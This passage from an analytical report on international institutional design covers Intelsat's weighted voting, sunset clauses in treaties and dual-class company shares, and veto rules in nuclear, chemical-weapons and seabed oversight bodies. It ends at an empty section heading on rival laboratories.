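New members could change this balance while the United States kept its majority, because their admission reduced the founders' votes but left the required margins the same. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 points the United States needed from other members, without any European help. If these newcomers took the full 17%, they could supply the 12.5 points alone. The United States would then have had more potential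 partners, though the newcomers were not obliged to vote with it.

American control came from management as well as votes. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system under the committee's supervision. A Belgian Chamber of Representatives paper on the later agreements noted that the interim Intelsat was a consortium that could act only through COMSAT. The committee had to approve every satellite contract above $500,000, but it also had to honour contracts that COMSAT had signed before the agreement opened for signature, including one for Intelsat's first satellite.

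### The rival that stayed outside

In February 1964, the Soviet Union accepted an American offer of talks. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended holding them in June, because by then the negotiations with Europe should have advanced far enough to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". In Geneva, Soviet delegates objected that the American majority was based on telephone traffic, which gave little weight to television, and that the committee could impose onerous terms on countries that joined later. The Americans answered that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

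The Soviet Union would have had very little voting power under these rules. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, so its international telephone traffic would have earned it few votes. Its quota would also have come out of the 17% for newcomers. Even with all 17%, it could not have blocked any decision alone, because the other members would still have had far more than the 12.5 points needed in addition to the American votes.

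In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which its *Establishment Agreement* describes as open to other countries. Intersputnik remained small, while Intelsat grew from 11 members in 1964 to 79 in 1971 and 110 by 1985. Intelsat had reached every continent two years before Intersputnik existed, so this difference does not show that governments liked Intelsat's voting rules. The Soviet Union, which most needed protection from American votes, had declined to join Intelsat but was willing to buy its service. Washburn mentions that it was using Intelsat by 1985.

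### The promise to renegotiate

The American position paper of February 1964 said that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", while the United States had a monopoly on launchers and satellite technology. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one. Both sides expected Europe's technology to improve, which gave Europe reason to postpone the final settlement and the United States reason to make the interim terms last.

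Article IX of the agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and members would aim for the new rules to take effect by 1 January 1970. The permanent arrangements had to protect existing investments, be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and let all parties contribute to general policy. The article prescribed no vote shares, and it allowed the committee to consider making the interim arrangements permanent.

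Article XV kept the interim rules in force until permanent ones replaced them, so if the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority and COMSAT would have remained manager. The Europeans had obtained a duty to negotiate and a timetable, but no date on which American privileges would end.

The United States got a quick agreement. The interim rules took effect on 20 August 1964, the day they opened for signature, because they needed only two governments to sign. COMSAT launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. Global coverage followed in 1969, about two years after the agreement's target date but in time to broadcast the moon landing. Some of this speed had little to do with the bargain over votes, because COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before Intelsat existed. Agreement with Europe mattered more for ground stations, investment and political support.

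### The talks of 1969 to 1971

The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington in February 1969. The first American chief delegate expected to finish in a single session, but the talks took 27 months. The negotiations involved 69 members instead of the original small group, and most wanted an international organisation to replace what Washburn called "a creature of the United States".

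*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements*, a 1969 INTELSAT conference document, shows one way votes could shift. It proposed measuring each member's actual use and adjusting its investment share to match. A member with a 3% quota that accounted for 4% of use would gain a percentage point. Under such a rule, the American share would fall as traffic elsewhere grew, without another negotiation.

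Members also had to decide what would happen if one of them refused the new terms. In *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, English (1969) circulated a proposed American paper which concluded that permanent arrangements could take effect without every existing member, and that any member that stayed out would receive a fair financial settlement. Under this proposal, a single dissatisfied government could not have kept the interim rules in force.

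Japan and Australia, two of the countries that the United States had brought in as a counterweight to Europe, proposed the compromise that broke the deadlock in 1970. A working group turned it into a draft, and a final conference agreed on the text in May 1971. By then Washburn was both leading the American delegation and chairing the conference. The agreements took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed, three years later than planned under the interim agreement.

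| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, with a minimum of 50.6% | At most 40%, whatever its use |
| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT under contract, with full control passing to Intelsat's own staff by 1979 |
| Regional satellite systems | Excluded | Allowed after a review |
| Body in which all countries had equal votes | None | Assembly of Parties |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could no longer pass even a routine decision alone. According to Washburn, COMSAT also gave up its veto. COMSAT kept some of the work because the agreements required Intelsat's staff to contract out operations as far as practicable.

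Negotiators argued for weeks over regional systems. The United States wanted a single global system, while the Europeans wanted the right to launch satellites for their own region. In a memo now in the National Archives, an American official recommended instructing COMSAT to vote against a European plan that would not need Intelsat's approval. Under the compromise in Article XIV(d), members planning a separate system had to submit it to Intelsat, which would judge whether it was technically compatible and whether it would do significant economic harm. Intelsat's finding was only a recommendation, and the agreement contained no sanctions for ignoring it.

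Europe won this freedom despite American opposition, but the United States later benefited from it. In 1985 American regulators approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead without losing its membership even if Intelsat objected.

### Why the United States kept its promise

The Americans could have kept the interim rules in force by refusing to agree on anything else. Washburn gives COMSAT much of the credit for their consent to new ones. He says its managers recognised that an organisation with so many members had to change, and knew that other countries' use of satellites was growing faster than American use. Washburn described the outcome as sensible and fair, though he had some reason to, since he had led the negotiation himself. He also remembered that COMSAT's chairman, General James McCormack, seemed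 to take it as a defeat.

An expected decline in the American share of traffic only partly explains the concession, because the interim agreement would have protected the American majority even as other countries' traffic grew. But keeping that majority meant paying for more than half of the investment, which would have been a worse bargain if the American share of traffic fell.

The United States also still depended on the other members. Their ground stations carried the traffic at the far end of every international link, and they could vote on frequencies outside Intelsat. By 1971 Europe had better prospects of building its own satellites than in 1964. Breaking the promise might have driven members towards the kind of rival system that the United States had founded Intelsat to avoid.

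By then the United States had also obtained most of what it wanted from early control. Forethought argues that the choice of satellite type was the most important early decision, because it determined whether developing countries could afford to take part. The United States had secured high-orbit satellites that stay above the same point on Earth, and these already covered the globe. It gave up votes on later decisions that mattered less to it. COMSAT also stayed on as manager, with a shrinking role, for 15 years after the interim agreement.

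The stakes were lower than in many other fields because Intelsat did not carry the most sensitive military traffic. In early 1964 the Defense Department and COMSAT discussed a shared system in which up to half the capacity would serve the American government. The European Conference called the plan a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system. Armed forces later set up their own satellite systems. The United States could therefore lose a vote in Intelsat without giving other governments a say over its military communications.

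## Do time-limited privileges end when they are supposed to?

A privilege is most likely to end on time if nobody has to agree to end it. The EU's old voting weights ended on schedule in 2017 because governments did not have to vote to remove them, whereas Intelsat's interim rules would have stayed in force if the talks on permanent ones had failed. Whether a privilege ends on time therefore depends largely on what the founders decide should happen in a deadlock.

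### Why states write end dates into treaties

States often sign agreements without knowing who will gain most from them in ten years. Barbara Koremenos (2005) argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that a finite term protects them against this uncertainty. Each state commits only for a period it can more or less foresee, and can then renegotiate with better information. A state that would refuse a permanent deal may accept a temporary one.

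Koremenos tested the theory on 234 agreements drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. One set of coders judged how uncertain the gains were and another recorded the terms, so that neither judgement would influence the other. The coders found high uncertainty in 60% of the agreements, and these were more likely to have an end date. Her book *The Continent of International Law* reports that over 80% of economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental ones.

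An end date helped a coffee cartel settle a dispute over votes. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that they could not have settled this without a limited term. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8% under the last. Brazil could not have refused to renegotiate without risking the quota system that supported the price of its main export. IMF quotas, by contrast, stay in force until members with 85% of the votes agree to change them.

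End dates also seem to speed up negotiations. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found that states took twice as long to negotiate agreements without an end date as finite or otherwise short-term ones. This may be partly because states set end dates in fields where they find it easier to agree.

Most of the clauses in these studies end a whole agreement, so every party loses something. If a clause ends only one member's privilege, only that member loses, so it has more reason to resist the clause and less reason to offer anything in exchange.

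### The review conference that never met

The UN's founders gave opponents of the veto an easier route to a conference on revising the Charter. Normally, two thirds of the General Assembly and a set number of Security Council members must agree to call one. Under Article 109(3), if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's 11 members could call one at that session, and no permanent member could veto the decision.

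The United States, itself a veto holder, was the strongest supporter of a conference. In its *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, written for that session, the State Department hoped that world opinion might induce the Soviet Union to ratify a few amendments. The Soviet bloc opposed a conference, and Britain and France strongly opposed deciding on one at that time. Many smaller states also had doubts, and the State Department saw no strong demand from any substantial number of governments.

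Governments had little reason to want a conference, because all five permanent members would still have to ratify every amendment. They expected the Soviet Union to reject any limit on the veto. Developing countries wanted amendments on economic and colonial issues, but expected other permanent members to reject them. Some governments feared that a conference would only worsen the Cold War.

The Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference but left the date open. An American draft resolution, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, proposed a review under "auspicious international circumstances", and members have never agreed that such circumstances exist. Under Article 109(3), permanent members could not veto the calling of a conference but could still veto its results, so members had little to gain by calling one. The G4's proposal to decide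 on new members' vetoes after 15 years relies on a similar review, but in that case deadlock would hurt the new members.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, accepts the five permanent members of the Security Council as nuclear powers and forbids nuclear weapons to all its other members. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would work. They obtained an initial term of 25 years. Koremenos cites these negotiations as evidence for her theory.

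Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a majority of the parties was to decide after 25 years whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not include termination as an option or specify what would happen if no option won a majority. At the 1995 conference in New York, more than 100 of the roughly 180 parties sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, so everybody knew it would win a vote, and the conference adopted the extension without one on 11 May. Indonesia and several other states had wanted successive 25-year terms, which would have given them another chance to bargain in 2020.

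In exchange, the states without nuclear weapons received:

- stronger reviews of the treaty every five years, with more preparatory meetings;
- a set of principles that called for a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and progressive cuts in nuclear arsenals;
- a resolution, sponsored by Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

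States extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently in return for promises that carried no penalty if broken. They finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. They have not negotiated a treaty on nuclear material for weapons or created a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons, and a dispute over the zone left the 2015 review conference without an agreed outcome. The United States and Russia did cut their arsenals heavily, mainly through agreements between themselves.

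The 1995 deadline gave the other states less leverage than it might seem. If the treaty had collapsed, the five nuclear powers would have kept their weapons, and each of the other members would have had to worry about its neighbours acquiring some. Egypt or Indonesia could threaten to withhold its vote, but could hardly threaten to let the treaty lapse. In the coffee agreement, by contrast, the members with the largest shares also had a lot to lose if the deal ended.

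### Japan and the naval ratios

Any one party could end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. This allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage, although its navy had wanted 70%. Japan accepted partly because Britain and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, also believed that Japan would fall further behind in an unlimited arms race.

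The treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after any party gave notice. Notice from one party would end it for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time for the treaty to end in 1936, and then asked for equal limits at a new conference in London. When Britain and the United States refused, Japan walked out in January 1936. The treaty expired at the end of that year.

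Britain and the United States thus lost their privilege, without their consent, on the first date the treaty allowed. Unlike the states without nuclear weapons in 1995, Japan had become willing to give up the limits on everyone else. But Japan did not gain equality. The United States had far more industrial capacity, and in 1940 it ordered a fleet that Japan could not match, as Katō had feared. A right to end an agreement helps a disadvantaged state change the terms only if the other parties would rather offer better terms than lose the agreement.

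### The snapback on Iran

In July 2015 the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran as part of a deal that limited the country's nuclear programme. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a normal resolution to do so. Resolution 2231 therefore provided that if a party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto could not prevent their return, because blocking that resolution would help bring the sanctions back.

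This "snapback" resembled the WTO's rule that a dispute report passes unless everyone rejects it. It also let Germany, which had no seat on the Council, start a process that Russia could not stop. Russia and China gave up their ability to protect Iran from the old sanctions, but only until 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire.

The first dispute over the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was whether the United States could still trigger it after leaving the nuclear deal in 2018. The United States tried to do so in August 2020, but nearly all the other Security Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving, and the Council's president took no action.

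France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so would have lapsed. They had offered to support a delay if Iran gave inspectors access again, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Security Council's 15 votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the whole arrangement by six months also received four. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

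Russia and China refused to recognise the snapback, which had restored the sanctions without their consent but could not compel them to help with enforcement. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its procedure for disputes. On 18 October they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired and the matter was closed. In September 2026 they vetoed an American draft resolution on monitoring the sanctions.

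The time limit worked in the sense that no party can use the snapback now. It also gave the Europeans a reason to act in 2025, because they would have lost the power for good if they had waited. A member whose veto was about to expire might similarly use it in a way whose effects would outlast the veto.

### Terms that the leader renews

President Trump's Board of Peace, which he set up to resolve conflicts, puts time limits on its members but not on its chairman, Trump himself. Only states he invites can join, according to AFP (2026). The text of the charter, reproduced by the blog North Coast Voices (2026), limits each member to three years from the date the charter takes effect, unless the chairman renews its term. Ordinary terms therefore all end on the same date, regardless of when a state joined. Members that pay more than $1 billion in cash within the first year are exempt from the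 limit.

According to CTV News, the chairman also chooses an executive board whose members serve two-year terms, and he can remove them sooner. Humanist Perspectives' *Board of Peace* describes his position as indefinite and notes that members' decisions need his approval. A member that opposes him therefore risks its seat, though its term cannot expire if it has paid the $1 billion. The time limit here adds to the leader's power, whereas in the other cases it protected weaker members from a lasting privilege.

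Humanist Perspectives lists Brazil, France, Norway, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom as states that were invited but did not sign. Trump withdrew Canada's invitation after its prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at Davos against coercion in trade. The seven refusals are weak evidence about the three-year terms, because the chairman's power over decisions was reason enough to stay away.

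The Security Council placed a stricter limit on the Board's work in Gaza, which it authorised in November 2025 only until the end of 2027. Any permanent member can veto an extension, so Trump cannot renew the authorisation alone.

### Sunsets on founders' votes in companies

The best measurements of time-limited control come from the stock market. Many companies have dual-class shares, which usually give the founder ten votes per share and outside investors one. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) reports that over 40% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had them. Investors often ask for a sunset, which converts the founder's shares to one vote each on a set date, when the founder's stake falls below a set fraction of all shares, or when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated or leaves.

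Founders seldom agree to an early expiry date for their extra votes. *Dual Class* (Jenkins, 2025) summarises a survey of 259 American companies with dual-class shares. Almost four fifths had a sunset clause, but only a few dozen had one based on time, and six of those took effect within the seven years that a leading investors' group recommends. Most sunsets depend on the founder leaving a post, according to ISS-Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures*, and a founder can put that off for decades.

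Some sunsets have taken effect as written, as at the review site Yelp, but founders have also postponed them. The clearest case is The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, which Berger, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2023), in *Extending Dual Class Stock*, describe in detail. Its founder, Jeff Green, was due to lose his extra votes once the special shares fell below 10% of the total. By March 2020 they were down to 11.2%. Green negotiated with a committee of directors and agreed to replace this trigger with a five-year limit and some new rights for other shareholders. The company postponed the shareholders' meeting by two weeks to look for support, and 52% of the shares not connected to Green approved the change. A court upheld it in 2022. (Berger's law firm represented Green.)

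The new limit was due to end Green's extra votes on 22 December 2025. Boardroom Alpha records that the company proposed that year to move the date to 2035. In *Double Trouble*, Grogan-Fenn (2025) criticised the company for combining this with an unrelated change to shareholders' right to a jury trial, which meant shareholders had to accept or reject both together. They approved the package in September, according to Simply Wall St. Even an automatic sunset can fail if the holder of the extra votes is still in charge when the sunset falls due and can decide what to offer shareholders and when they vote.

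Berger and colleagues want companies to write the conditions for an extension into their founding rules, such as who must approve it and what the founder must have achieved. They argue that founders who doubt they can get an extension will otherwise ask for a longer initial term.

### What happens to a company's value

Kim and colleagues studied American companies from 1971 to 2022, including about 230 that adopted dual-class shares after listing and 350 that abolished them. They compared each group, before and after the change, with companies that kept their existing structure. They measured value by Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets, and used patents as a sign of the founder's effort.

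| Change | Effect on Tobin's q | Effect on patents |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting extra votes | Rises by 0.21, but the gain is essentially gone after ten years | Lasting rise |
| Abolishing extra votes | Falls, then returns to its earlier level | Lasting fall |

Investors also reacted differently to young and old companies. When a company no more than 12 years old announced it would adopt extra votes, its shares rose on average by 2.9% more than expected, while the figure for older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that dual-class companies start out more highly valued than others but tend to lose this advantage with age. They suggest that founders gradually sell their shares but keep their votes, and so bear less of the losses from bad decisions.

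This pattern seems to favour a sunset after about ten years, but Kim and colleagues warn against that conclusion. In their model, founders work harder when shareholders can't dismiss them once the work is done, so a sunset reduces the reward for early effort. As evidence, they point out that abolishing extra votes did not noticeably change the value of companies that already had a sunset, and infer that those companies' founders had been putting in less effort all along. A simpler explanation is that investors knew the extra votes would end and could have already allowed for it in the share price.

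*Riding off into the Sunset*, a study of recent American listings, is more favourable to sunsets. Companies whose founders had extra votes with a sunset did better after listing than companies with no extra votes or permanent ones, especially if the sunset depended on the founder's death, incapacity or departure. To separate the effect of the shares from that of the type of company that chooses them, the study used founders' cultural traits and the involvement of Silicon Valley law firms, which are assumed to affect the choice of shares but not later performance. That assumption is open to doubt, since a good law firm may attract better companies. The study also found less risk-taking and lower-quality innovation in companies with sunsets, which partly supports the warning from Kim and colleagues.

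### From founders to states

Leading states can face the same problem that extra votes solve for a founder. A leading state may pay for satellites or a bank's capital and then find that the other members can outvote it. If it expects to lose control soon after spending the money, it may invest less or build alone. This is an argument for letting the leader keep its early control until it has had time to benefit from its investment, as the United States did in Intelsat.

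The decline in value with age probably has a parallel in international institutions too, though nobody has measured it. France and the United Kingdom have the same veto as in 1945 but a much smaller share of the world's power, much like founders who keep their votes while their shareholding shrinks. But the figure of about ten years comes from American companies and has no obvious meaning for a treaty organisation. International bodies have no share price, so researchers would have to agree on another measure of success before running a similar comparison.

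The most popular kind of sunset, triggered when a founder retires or dies, does not carry over to states. A treaty could instead use a leader's share of world output or of the organisation's budget as the trigger, but the leader would then have an interest in how members calculate that share. Outside investors can also sell their shares if a founder extends control, whereas a state that leaves the IMF or the UN has no similar institution to join.

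The largest difference between sunsets in companies and those between states is enforcement. When a company's sunset falls due, the shares convert under its charter, and a shareholder can go to court if the founder ignores it. In the dispute over Iran, by contrast, Russia and the European powers read the same resolution in opposite ways, and no court settled the matter. A state can deny that its privilege has expired, and the other members then have to decide whether to carry on without its cooperation.

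## Have rivals accepted oversight of dangerous technology without a veto?

Rival powers have let majorities order inspections and judge the results, but they have nearly always kept a veto over sanctions and force. A body that oversees a dangerous technology has to find out what states are doing, set rules, and punish states that break them. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed an authority whose members could not veto punishment, but the Soviet Union refused. Most later bodies separated the three tasks and left serious punishment to the UN Security Council.

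### The American offer of 1946

The UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 states in January 1946. The American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his plan at the commission's first meeting on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and manage every plant that could make bomb material in dangerous quantities. It would license and inspect less dangerous work. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise a secret programme. Inspection would also be simpler, because any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation in itself.

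States would agree in advance on penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or worked under its licence;
- wilfully interfering with its activities;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

Under Baruch's plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. Baruch argued that a state seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that this left too little time for debate.

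The United States would keep its bombs until the controls and penalties were working. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its technical knowledge. The treaty would divide this transition into stages, but Baruch did not propose a timetable.

Baruch added the ban on vetoes himself, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress. The State Department report from which he took most of his plan did not mention sanctions. Its technical advisers expected the seizure of a plant to give other states about a year's warning, during which they could go to war with conventional weapons. The group that wrote the report unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties, apparently because they thought them unworkable, but President Truman approved the penalties.

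The United States risked little by making this offer, because it was unlikely to need a veto. The Security Council then had 11 members and needed seven votes to act, and most members usually sided with the United States. The Soviet Union would have given up the same right but was likely to need it. Without a veto, it could have stopped sanctions only if four other members also withheld their votes, and it could rely only on Poland. A year earlier, the United States had insisted on a veto so that others could not outvote it on the use of force. The offer is therefore only weak evidence that a leading state will accept being outvoted on such decisions.

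### Soviet objections and counter-offers

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June 1946 with a draft treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, he would have considered enforcement measures only after the ban took effect.

Gromyko objected to the loss of the veto on legal and political grounds. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he agreed that violators should be punished but insisted that the Charter required the five permanent members to be unanimous. Dropping this requirement, he said, meant assuming from the start that the great powers would be the ones to break the rules.

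The two sides disagreed just as sharply about the order of the stages, because each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and plants to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

The third objection was to foreigners on Soviet territory. The sociologist Edward Shils, who followed the talks closely, pointed out in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet leadership regarded secrecy as one of its main defences, and that the American plan would have brought in foreign managers as well as inspectors.

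On inspection, however, the Soviet position changed repeatedly:

| Date | Soviet position on control |
|---|---|
| July 1946 | Each state punishes violations on its own territory |
| October 1946 | National control is sufficient |
| November–December 1946 | International inspection bodies, which may decide by majority "in appropriate cases" |
| February 1947 | An amendment implies international management of existing plants; Moscow rejects this in March |
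| June 1947 | Periodic inspection, normally of declared plants only, with special investigations if there are grounds for suspicion |
| 1948 | All bombs to be destroyed within 90 days, whether or not there is a treaty on control |

Soviet archives partly explain this shift. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser to the delegation warned Moscow in October 1946 that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November, Foreign Minister Molotov proposed adding international inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. Under the eventual offer, inspectors would normally have visited only declared plants, so they would have had little chance of finding a secret one.

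On 30 December 1946 the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included the ban on vetoes. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto the plan. The Commission gave up in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Was the veto the real obstacle?

Shils thought the quarrel over the veto was avoidable and unimportant. If a great power broke the treaty and refused to back down, the others would have to go to war or let it succeed, however the Security Council voted. The Canadian delegate, General McNaughton, had made the same point during the talks. Baruch attempted a compromise, under which the veto would disappear only for offences the treaty defined in advance, but the French and Canadian delegates were not impressed. Britain's delegate also thought different wording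 might have won unanimous support.

Bechhoefer, a historian whom Wu quotes, considered the order of the stages "perhaps the most fundamental divergence". Neither side produced a timetable under which the United States would give up its bombs as controls on other states took hold. Shils called this a serious American omission. Bechhoefer suggests that the United States offered no timetable because it had demobilised so much of its army by January 1947 that, without the bomb, it would have been almost defenceless against the Soviet Union.

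The Soviet archives point to a more basic obstacle, Stalin's determination to have his own bomb. He ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up his. This is a participant's recollection, but it fits what Stalin did. It also counts against Shils's suggestion, made in 1948 without access to these records, that Soviet leaders obstructed the talks because they did not understand the bomb's importance.

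A concession on the veto would therefore probably not have produced a treaty, but it might have narrowed the dispute. Wu regards the Soviet offer to let inspectors work under majority rule as a missed opportunity, because the authority of a control body was much less sensitive than the veto. Under the offer, a majority would have controlled inspections and the Security Council would have decided on punishment. The next nuclear agency divided these tasks in much the same way.

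### Majority votes at the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. It inspects nuclear plants and materials but does not own them. Under its statute, each of the 35 members of its Board of Governors has one vote. The outgoing board chooses 13 members for their advanced nuclear technology, including at least one from each region, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22. The leading nuclear states can therefore count on a seat, but none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. Forethought lists the budget and the election of the Director General among the exceptions, which need two thirds.

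If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and report the case to the Security Council. The board cannot impose economic sanctions or authorise force.

On 4 February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted in favour after the Western powers agreed that the Council would not act before March. In December the Council unanimously imposed its first sanctions on Iran, after Russia and China had weakened the text.

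On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against, joined only by Burkina Faso. The board counted only votes cast. Had it required two thirds of all its members, the resolution would have fallen five votes short. The board did not immediately refer the case to the Council. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and after American strikes on its nuclear sites Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In November the board demanded, again by 19 votes to 3, that Iran account for its enriched uranium. A majority can make such a demand over the objections of two great powers, but inspectors still need the host government to let them in.

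The great powers had good reason to accept these rules, because inspectors mainly inspect other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, but not the five recognised nuclear powers. A majority can't extend the requirement to those five on its own, because any amendment to the treaty needs the votes of all five.

### Inspections that a majority must stop

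The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a harder test because it bans chemical weapons for every member. The United States and Russia, which had the largest declared stockpiles, both joined. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 41 seats. The convention divides 40 of them among five regions, and the other alternates between Asia and Latin America. As a rule, 16 of the seats go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their region. No country has a permanent seat, and Russia failed to win re-election in November 2023. Substantive decisions need two thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

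Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The Council has 12 hours to stop it, but only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An accused state therefore needs 31 other members to vote to stop an inspection. If inspections needed approval by an ordinary two-thirds majority, it would need only 14 members to withhold their support. The WTO's rule on dispute reports and the snapback of sanctions on Iran work in a similar way.

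No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and an inspection that found nothing would clear the accused. When Britain accused Russia of the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the OPCW to help identify the poison but did not ask for an inspection in Russia. Nobody knows whether a great power would comply with one. The American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which gives the United States a veto at home that the convention does not provide.

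Syria tested the majority rules more fully. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into who had carried out chemical attacks there. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible. Russia argued that this usurped the powers of the Security Council, but could not block it. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, with 29 votes in favour, one more than necessary. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote, by 87 votes to 15.

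This went further than fact-finding, because a majority had punished a state that Russia was protecting. But the penalty was mild. Under the convention, members can suspend one another's rights and recommend joint measures, but the gravest cases go to the UN, where Russia could still veto sanctions. Any member can also block an amendment to the convention's basic obligations by voting against it at the conference called to consider it, although a two-thirds vote can change the lists of controlled chemicals.

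### A seat that the United States has not taken

The International Seabed Authority, though it governs deep-sea mining rather than weapons, shows how far other states would go to bring in a leading state that could act alone. The United States refused to sign the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea largely because of its mining rules. Among other things, it objected to mandatory technology transfers and to a review conference that could have imposed amendments on members that opposed them.

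A 1994 agreement dropped both and gave the Council's chambers the power to block decisions. The original text gave one seat in the chamber of large consumers to the largest consumer of the minerals. The agreement instead reserves that seat for the country that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force, in November 1994. That country is the United States, so China cannot take the seat however much it consumes or however large its economy becomes. The United States would still need two of the other three members of its chamber to block a decision. It would have more power over financial matters, because the five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on the finance committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus.

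The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the convention. Ratification needs two thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can block it, and in 2012 that many declared their opposition. American negotiators had accepted the revised terms, so Forethought's suggestion that the Authority lost the United States by refusing weighted votes seems too simple. Opponents in the Senate also disliked paying royalties to an international body and saw little need to join one.

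Recent events suggest that the United States prefers to permit seabed mining on its own rather than through the International Seabed Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, including for mining in international waters. A subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days. In July the Authority's Council ended another session without agreeing on rules for commercial mining, but it told its legal and technical experts to examine whether companies were breaching their exploration contracts with the Authority. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration shortened the American procedure by letting companies apply for exploration and mining permits together. The Authority's members can discipline companies that hold its contracts, but they have no vote on what the United States permits.

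### Rivals in one laboratory

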